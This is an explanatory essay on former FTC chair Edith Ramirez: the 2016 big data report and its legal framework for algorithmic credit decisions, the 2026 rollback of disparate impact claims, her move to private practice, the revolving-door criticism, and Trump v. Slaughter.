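In January 2016 the commissioners voted 4–0 to approve a report with the same title as the workshop. Ramirez said in the FTC's announcement that the potential benefits of big data were significant, but that companies had to avoid "harmful exclusion or discrimination".

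The commissioners described benefits as well as dangers. Schools had used data to find students for advanced classes whom teachers would not have recommended. LexisNexis had built a credit score that included professional licenses and property ownership, which could help people with little borrowing history.

Their best example of data determinism predated the term. In 2008, the credit card marketer CompuCredit settled FTC allegations that it had treated customers as riskier if they used their cards for marriage counseling, therapy or tire repairs, based on its experience with other customers. However, the FTC objected that CompuCredit had not disclosed the practice. That argument would have been much harder to use against a company that openly disclosed such a scoring system.

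### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

Ramirez called the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 the first "big data" privacy law. It covers companies that compile and sell reports for decisions about credit, jobs, insurance, housing and similar matters. These companies must take reasonable steps to make the reports as accurate as possible, let people see their own information, and correct errors. A lender or employer that rejects someone because of a report must tell that person, so that they can check it.

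The Act also covers some data brokers. Spokeo, which built profiles partly from social networks and marketed them to recruiters, paid $800,000 in 2012. Instant Checkmate, which advertised to people looking for background checks on nannies and housekeepers, paid $550,000 in 2014. Both had posted disclaimers saying the Act did not cover them, but the disclaimers did not exempt them.

The 2016 report also took a new legal position related to data determinism. In 2011, the FTC's staff had written that information which does not identify a specific person is not a consumer report. The commissioners now rejected that view. For example, a lender might ask an applicant for her ZIP code and details of her shopping and social media habits, remove her name, and send the rest to an analytics firm that scores people with the same characteristics. If the firm prepared the score for a decision about that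 particular applicant, the commissioners would probably treat it as a consumer report, and she would have the Act's protections.

The Act still left large gaps. It does not apply when a company judges its customers using only its own dealings with them. If a lender used a general ranking of ZIP codes found online to shape its policies, the ranking would probably also fall outside the definition, although a rejected applicant could still ask what kind of information the lender had relied on.

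### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act

Accuracy and error correction do not help much if an accurate prediction is discriminatory. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance. It was the only one of the main federal discrimination laws in the 2016 report that the FTC enforced. Other agencies handled discrimination in employment and housing, so the FTC could do less about biased hiring algorithms than about biased lending.

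The FTC explained two ways of proving a violation. One is "disparate treatment," which means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. For example, a lender may not refuse single people even if its data shows that they repay less often than married people.

"Disparate impact" means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, which could be unlawful even without intent to discriminate. The FTC's example was a lender that uses ZIP codes to decide on loans. Suppose the lender rejects everyone from certain ZIP codes, where 40% of its black applicants but only 10% of its white applicants live. The rule would exclude black applicants at four times the rate of white applicants, although the lender never considered race.

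Such a rule was not automatically illegal. The lender could defend it by showing a legitimate business need, such as avoiding defaults, but could still lose if another method, perhaps looking at each applicant's own payment record, would have met that need with less harm. In two cases from 2008 and 2009, the FTC had alleged disparate impact against mortgage lenders, claiming that they failed to monitor how loan officers used their discretion and that minority borrowers paid more as a result. The agency was now explaining how the same test would apply to an algorithm.

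It was harder to tell whether advertising violated the ECOA. An algorithm might show a single woman advertisements only for an expensive subprime credit card, although she would qualify for a cheaper one. If the cheaper card is open to everyone, the advertising alone would probably not violate the ECOA, but she may pay more because she never heard of that card.

### Section 5 and four questions for companies

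Section 5 filled some of the gaps, because it applies to most industries. Selling data can be unfair if the seller should know that the buyer will use it for fraud. The FTC had alleged this against ChoicePoint, which sold the records of more than 163,000 people to identity thieves. The FTC added that Section 5 "may also apply" to sales to customers who discriminate, but it cited no case in which it had established this.

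The commissioners then proposed four questions that companies should ask themselves.

*How representative is the data?* People sent more than 20 million tweets about Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Most came from Manhattan, and few came from harder-hit places such as Coney Island, where fewer people had smartphones and the power was out. An agency that used the tweets to decide where to send help would have sent it to the wrong place.

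*Does the model account for biases?* One hospital built a model based on its earlier students to identify good medical school applicants, and the model reproduced the prejudices of earlier admissions decisions. Fixing this kind of problem can require companies to collect more information, such as race. The FTC acknowledged this in a footnote and recommended disclosure and choice where appropriate. The extra collection is hard to reconcile with Ramirez's rule against unnecessary collection, unless checking for bias counts as a purpose in its own right.

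*How accurate are the predictions?* Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from search terms. Its estimates were accurate at first but later very inaccurate, possibly because news reports also led people to search. The harm a mistake causes matters as much as the number of mistakes. If 70% of the diaper buyers who receive a baby formula advertisement don't want formula, those buyers can throw the advertisement away. If a fraud detection tool flags people as risky because they don't use social media, some may be unable to get a phone contract and never learn why.

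One company found that employees who lived close to work stayed in their jobs longer. Another left commuting distance out of its hiring algorithm because neighborhoods differ in racial composition, giving up some predictive accuracy for fairness. The FTC did not say how much accuracy a company should give up.

### Ohlhausen's objection

Maureen Ohlhausen voted for the report but wrote separately that it should have paid more attention to competition. Businesses use big data to be accurate, she argued, and if one lender wrongly overlooks good customers, a competitor with a better algorithm can win them. She compared this to *Moneyball*, the book about how the Oakland baseball team used statistics to find players other teams undervalued. Poorer people might gain most, because nearly all high earners already have credit files, while better data could help lenders find reliable borrowers among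 people who have none. She warned that too much concern about "hypothetical harms" could discourage useful tools.

Other evidence in the report supports her. In one experiment, résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with African American-sounding names, so human decisions may be worse than the algorithms that replace them. The commissioners also described many potential harms without any measure of how often they occurred.

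But competition rewards profitable predictions even when it is unlawful to act on them. For example, a lender cannot legally act on a prediction that single people will repay less, even if the prediction is accurate and profitable. Competition also works slowly when people don't know why they were rejected, and it may not work at all if several lenders buy the same score. Ohlhausen's argument is therefore a good answer to the fear that companies will keep making costly mistakes, but a weaker answer to concerns about discrimination. She accepted that some abuses, such as lists of people who are easy to defraud, could undermine the market.

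### The limits of the report and federal policy in 2026

In the 2016 report, the FTC promised only to keep monitoring companies, raising awareness and enforcing existing law. The report made no rules and called for no new law, and the FTC wrote that it was "not intended to identify legal or policy gaps". The report was more cautious than the Aspen speech, in which Ramirez had asked Congress for privacy legislation. Its narrower aim probably made a unanimous vote easier, but left companies to answer the four questions themselves.

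The federal government has since abandoned the report's position on disparate impact in credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule effective July 21, 2026, provides that the Act does not authorize disparate impact claims. The Bureau reasoned that the Act contains no language about effects. Regulators had allowed such claims since 1977, relying on congressional committee reports, including a Senate report that said courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act authorizes these claims.

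The FTC followed on August 7, 2026. It announced that it would stop bringing disparate impact claims, finding no authority for them in the ECOA or Section 5, and modified three Biden-era settlements, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*. The FTC argued that "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently". That is true, but the test in the 2016 report let a lender justify a difference by business need. The agency will still pursue disparate treatment under the ECOA, so the lender in the ZIP code example would now risk FTC action mainly if it had picked the neighborhoods because of who lived there.

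The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups challenged the Bureau's rule in federal court on October 29, 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The FTC's statement does not override state or local law. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision still allows disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages.

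## Resignation and private practice, 2017 to 2026

### Leaving the FTC

Ramirez's term as a commissioner expired on September 25, 2015, according to Wikipedia's *Edith Ramirez*. No successor took office, so she kept running the agency for 16 more months. The big data report, the LabMD opinion and the Volkswagen settlement all date from that time.

On January 13, 2017, a week before Donald Trump's inauguration, Ramirez announced that she would resign. She told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that she planned to leave on February 10, and the newspaper expected her to remain chair until Trump picked a replacement. Maureen Ohlhausen, who had dissented from Ramirez's 2015 statement on unfair competition, took over as chair on January 25. Ramirez stayed on as an ordinary commissioner until her resignation took effect on February 10.

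FTC chairs customarily give up their seats when a new president replaces them as chair. Chief Justice John Roberts mentioned the custom in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) because Lina Khan had followed it in 2025.

Ramirez's departure left three of the five seats empty, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Chairwoman Ramirez Announces Resignation Effective February 10* noted. The Republican Joshua Wright had left in 2015 and Julie Brill in 2016. Only Ohlhausen, a Republican, and Terrell McSweeny, a Democrat, remained, and each could block the other.

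Mike Lee, the Republican chairman of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, thanked Ramirez for her service but pointed out that the agency "was meant to operate with five commissioners". He urged the next president to nominate new commissioners soon, according to the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Sens. Lee, Klobuchar Comment on FTC Chair Departure* (2017). Ramirez's seat stayed empty until Rebecca Slaughter took it in May 2018.

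### The farewell remarks

On January 17, Ramirez gave a farewell speech to the FTC's staff. She called the agency's history "a beacon of bipartisanship and expert analysis". She said the Progressive Era politicians who founded the FTC in 1914 wanted it to enforce the law firmly and to study how markets were changing. She thought President Woodrow Wilson and Louis Brandeis, the later Supreme Court justice, would be proud of what it had become.

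Ramirez credited the agency's strength to chairs of both parties. She recalled advice from William Kovacic, a Republican former chair, that great institutions depend on decades of accumulated effort and on leaders who don't look for immediate acclaim. She said she knew few people who respected the FTC as deeply as Ohlhausen did, and she expected the agency's work to "continue unabated" under the two remaining commissioners.

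In her farewell speech, Ramirez left out the Commission's disagreements, such as its split by party over the Sysco merger. But her description had a basis in fact. Commissioners of both parties took part in every major decision and agreed on many of them. The big data report and the LabMD decision, for example, were both unanimous.

### From enforcer to adviser

The law firm Hogan Lovells announced on September 6, 2017 that it had hired Ramirez, as Alexis reported for Bloomberg BNA. Instead of returning to her old firm, Quinn Emanuel, she became co-head of Hogan Lovells' antitrust practice with Suyong Kim, a partner in London. She divided her time between Washington and Los Angeles. The practice had 135 lawyers, according to Competition Policy International's *Former FTC Chairwoman Tapped by Hogan Lovells*. Ramirez also worked in the firm's privacy and cybersecurity group, which had another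 80 lawyers.

That morning, she gave a short interview to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She said she would be "tackling a lot of the same issues" as at the FTC, but would now help companies find solutions. She thought the central problem was still how companies could develop new technology while protecting consumers.

Ramirez did not think regulators and companies had to be adversaries, and she hoped her knowledge of the FTC would help clients with complicated questions. This fairly describes advice given before a dispute starts, but it fits litigation less well, because a litigator's job is to win for the client. Litigation was a large part of her new work. Silicon Flatirons' undated biography *Edith Ramirez* describes a practice of investigations and lawsuits, mainly for technology and life sciences companies. As chair, she had given priority to the technology and health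 care sectors.

### Equifax and YouTube

On September 7, 2017, the day after the firm announced her hiring, the credit reporting company Equifax disclosed one of the largest data breaches on record. Hackers had exploited a flaw in one of its websites to reach the personal data of about 143 million people. Critics alleged that Equifax had known about the flaw. The FTC took the unusual step of publicly confirming its investigation, according to Keller and Heckman's *Equifax Data Breach Prompts Federal and State Investigations, Federal Legislation, and Lawsuits*.

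Ramirez worked for Equifax after the breach. In her Aspen speech four years earlier, she had warned about breaches of large databases and called for penalties for companies with poor security. The work put her on the side of a company that had lost people's data, but it did not require her to abandon those views, since such a company needs competent advice.

Her work for YouTube, which Google owns, drew more criticism. The work concerned the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which restricts collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Ramirez first defended Google in a children's privacy case in Charleston, South Carolina, and her team got it dismissed in 2019.

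In September of that year, Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle the FTC's own case. The agency alleged that YouTube had used cookies, small files that track a person's browsing, to target advertisements to children without parental consent. It was the largest settlement under the Act since Congress passed it two decades earlier.

*Google taps former FTC chair to defend children's privacy suit* (Swift, 2019) reports that Ramirez filed papers in San Jose on November 22 to represent Google and YouTube. Nichole Hubbard, a California mother of a five-year-old, had filed the suit in October. She alleged that toy and media companies had used nursery rhymes and cartoons to draw children to their YouTube channels, where the companies could track and profile them. The toy companies Hubbard accused included Mattel, Ramirez's former client.

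### The criticism of former regulators

Jeff Chester, who runs the Center for Digital Democracy and had supported the children's privacy law from the start, told Swift that he was disappointed. Swift noted that Ramirez had no conflict of interest because she had left the FTC more than two and a half years earlier. But Chester's group and others had filed complaints about Google in 2015, while she was chair, and the Commission acted on them only under her successors. Ramirez did not respond to Swift's requests for comment.

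Chester's complaint about 2015 is more serious because it concerns how she used public power, but it does not show why the Commission held back. Agencies receive many more complaints than they can pursue.

Other critics object to the whole career path, arguing that former regulators sell companies the influence and inside knowledge they gained at public expense. *The FTC's Big Tech Revolving Door Problem*, Claypool's 2019 report for the consumer group Public Citizen, covers 41 top FTC officials from the previous two decades. He found that 31 had worked for companies on matters the FTC deals with, before or after their time there, and that 26 had such ties to the technology sector. He listed Ramirez among them because of her YouTube work.

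Her path was common. Brill had joined Hogan Lovells in 2016 before moving to Microsoft. Ohlhausen and McSweeny, the two commissioners who remained when Ramirez left, also went on to join large law firms. The Revolving Door Project's *Google's Settlement With The FTC Shows A Culture Of Corruption Thriving* (2019) reported a similar pattern among the agency's antitrust lawyers. Of those who had left since 2014 and whose later jobs the group could trace, more than half had gone to big law firms or corporate legal departments.

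Claypool thought such moves do harm because former officials may get access to the agency that other people lack, and officials still in office may go easy on companies that could later hire them.

The worry about access does not apply well to the YouTube lawsuits, because a judge, not the FTC, decides them. It applies better to Equifax, which the FTC was investigating, though much would depend on whether Ramirez dealt with her former colleagues herself.

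It is hard to test whether the hope of a later job affects decisions in office. Ramirez voted in 2013 to close the investigation of Google's search results and was defending Google in court six years later. This is weak evidence of a motive, because the FTC's lawyers had also advised against suing over search bias. She went against their advice when she opposed charges over the phone contracts, which invites more suspicion, but two Republican commissioners took the same position. She also oversaw major cases against Amazon and Volkswagen, which someone trying to please future clients might have avoided.

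In August 2019, The Hill published *Tech fight puts former FTC officials in high demand*. Hogan Lovells responded that Ramirez's YouTube work did not extend to the FTC's investigation. The signatures on the FTC settlement are consistent with this. As the Revolving Door Project pointed out, the first of Google's lawyers to sign was Christopher Olsen of another firm, Wilson Sonsini. Olsen was also a former FTC official, having been deputy director of its consumer protection bureau.

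The firm also gave its answer before Hubbard sued. Hubbard's lawsuit followed directly from the FTC's case. Taking on the lawsuit brought Ramirez closer to the agency's investigation, although she was still appearing before a court.

### Her present position and public statements

Hogan Lovells' biography *Edith Ramirez*, in its latest archived copy from August 2025, lists Ramirez as a partner in the antitrust and privacy practices but no longer as co-head of antitrust. On July 1, 2026, the firm merged with Cadwalader, Wickersham & Taft, an old Wall Street firm. The new firm has more than 3,200 lawyers and calls the deal the largest law firm merger in history (Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, 2026).

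It is unclear whether Ramirez moved to the merged firm. The legal directory Chambers ranked her among Washington's antitrust lawyers in 2024. Chambers' *Hogan Lovells Cadwalader* (2026) lists four ranked antitrust lawyers at the firm's Washington office, and she is not one of them. She may still work there, because Chambers ranks only a few of a firm's lawyers.

Her fullest known remarks about the FTC since she left are in the 2017 interview with the IAPP. She declined to advise the next commissioner, but said she was not worried about the agency, which she called nimble and "truly a 21st century agency". She spoke about technology in general and did not mention algorithms. She is not known to have made any later public statement about algorithms or AI, though she may have discussed them at conferences or with clients.

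### *Trump v. Slaughter*

President Trump fired Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the Commission's two Democrats, in March 2025. He told them that keeping them would not fit his administration's priorities, which was not one of the causes for removal the FTC Act allowed. Slaughter sued to get her job back.

Slaughter won at first in the lower courts, which followed the Supreme Court's 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. The Court had ruled that President Franklin Roosevelt could not fire an FTC commissioner without a cause listed in the FTC Act. The justices reasoned that the FTC worked mainly like a legislature or a court, and so did not exercise the president's executive power.

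The Supreme Court overruled that precedent in June 2026. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who cannot carry out every law alone and needs other officials to use that power for him. He concluded that the president must be free to dismiss those officials, because otherwise voters could not hold the president responsible for what they do. In his view, the FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, judges cases in its own proceedings and sues companies in federal court.

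Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), she wrote that no clause of the Constitution specifically covers the removal of such officials and that people in the early republic disagreed about it. She added that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be an exception. The Court had upheld similar protection for the Fed's governors the same day because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition".

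Ramirez had praised an agency in which both parties shared decisions. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's Republican chairman, cared more about control by an elected president. In an FTC statement on the firings, he said the power to remove commissioners was necessary for "democratic accountability". Shared decision-making and presidential control conflict when a president wants a case brought or dropped and a commissioner disagrees.

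Former officials disagree about how much the old protection against removal had done for bipartisanship. The American Antitrust Institute's *Rapporteur's Report "The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter"* (2026) summarizes a conference on August 3, 2026, where several of them discussed it. Ramirez did not speak there. Slaughter argued that chairs had sought compromises because they could not remove minority commissioners. Jon Leibowitz, Ramirez's predecessor as chair, said independence had let the FTC work on pay-for-delay deals without White House interference.

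Ohlhausen agreed that the agency had benefited from having both parties involved, but she gave more credit to its customs and thought some of them had begun to break down under President Biden. Bilal Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, pointed out that many agencies function well even though the president can fire their leaders.

Ohlhausen has a point about customs. Protection from removal was the same under Ramirez and Khan, so it cannot explain why commissioners cooperated more at some times than at others. But customs work only if both parties have members on the commission, and the protection kept minority commissioners in their seats. No more than three commissioners can still come from one party, but a president can now remove the other party's commissioners and leave their seats empty.

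When Ramirez left in February 2017, the two remaining commissioners came from different parties. At the start of 2026 the FTC again had only two commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, according to ICCFA's *Washington Update Transition at the FTC Continues*. In November, Trump nominated Christopher Mufarrige, a director at the agency, to the Commission, as Appel reported in *FTC's Mufarrige nominated to be commissioner* (2026).
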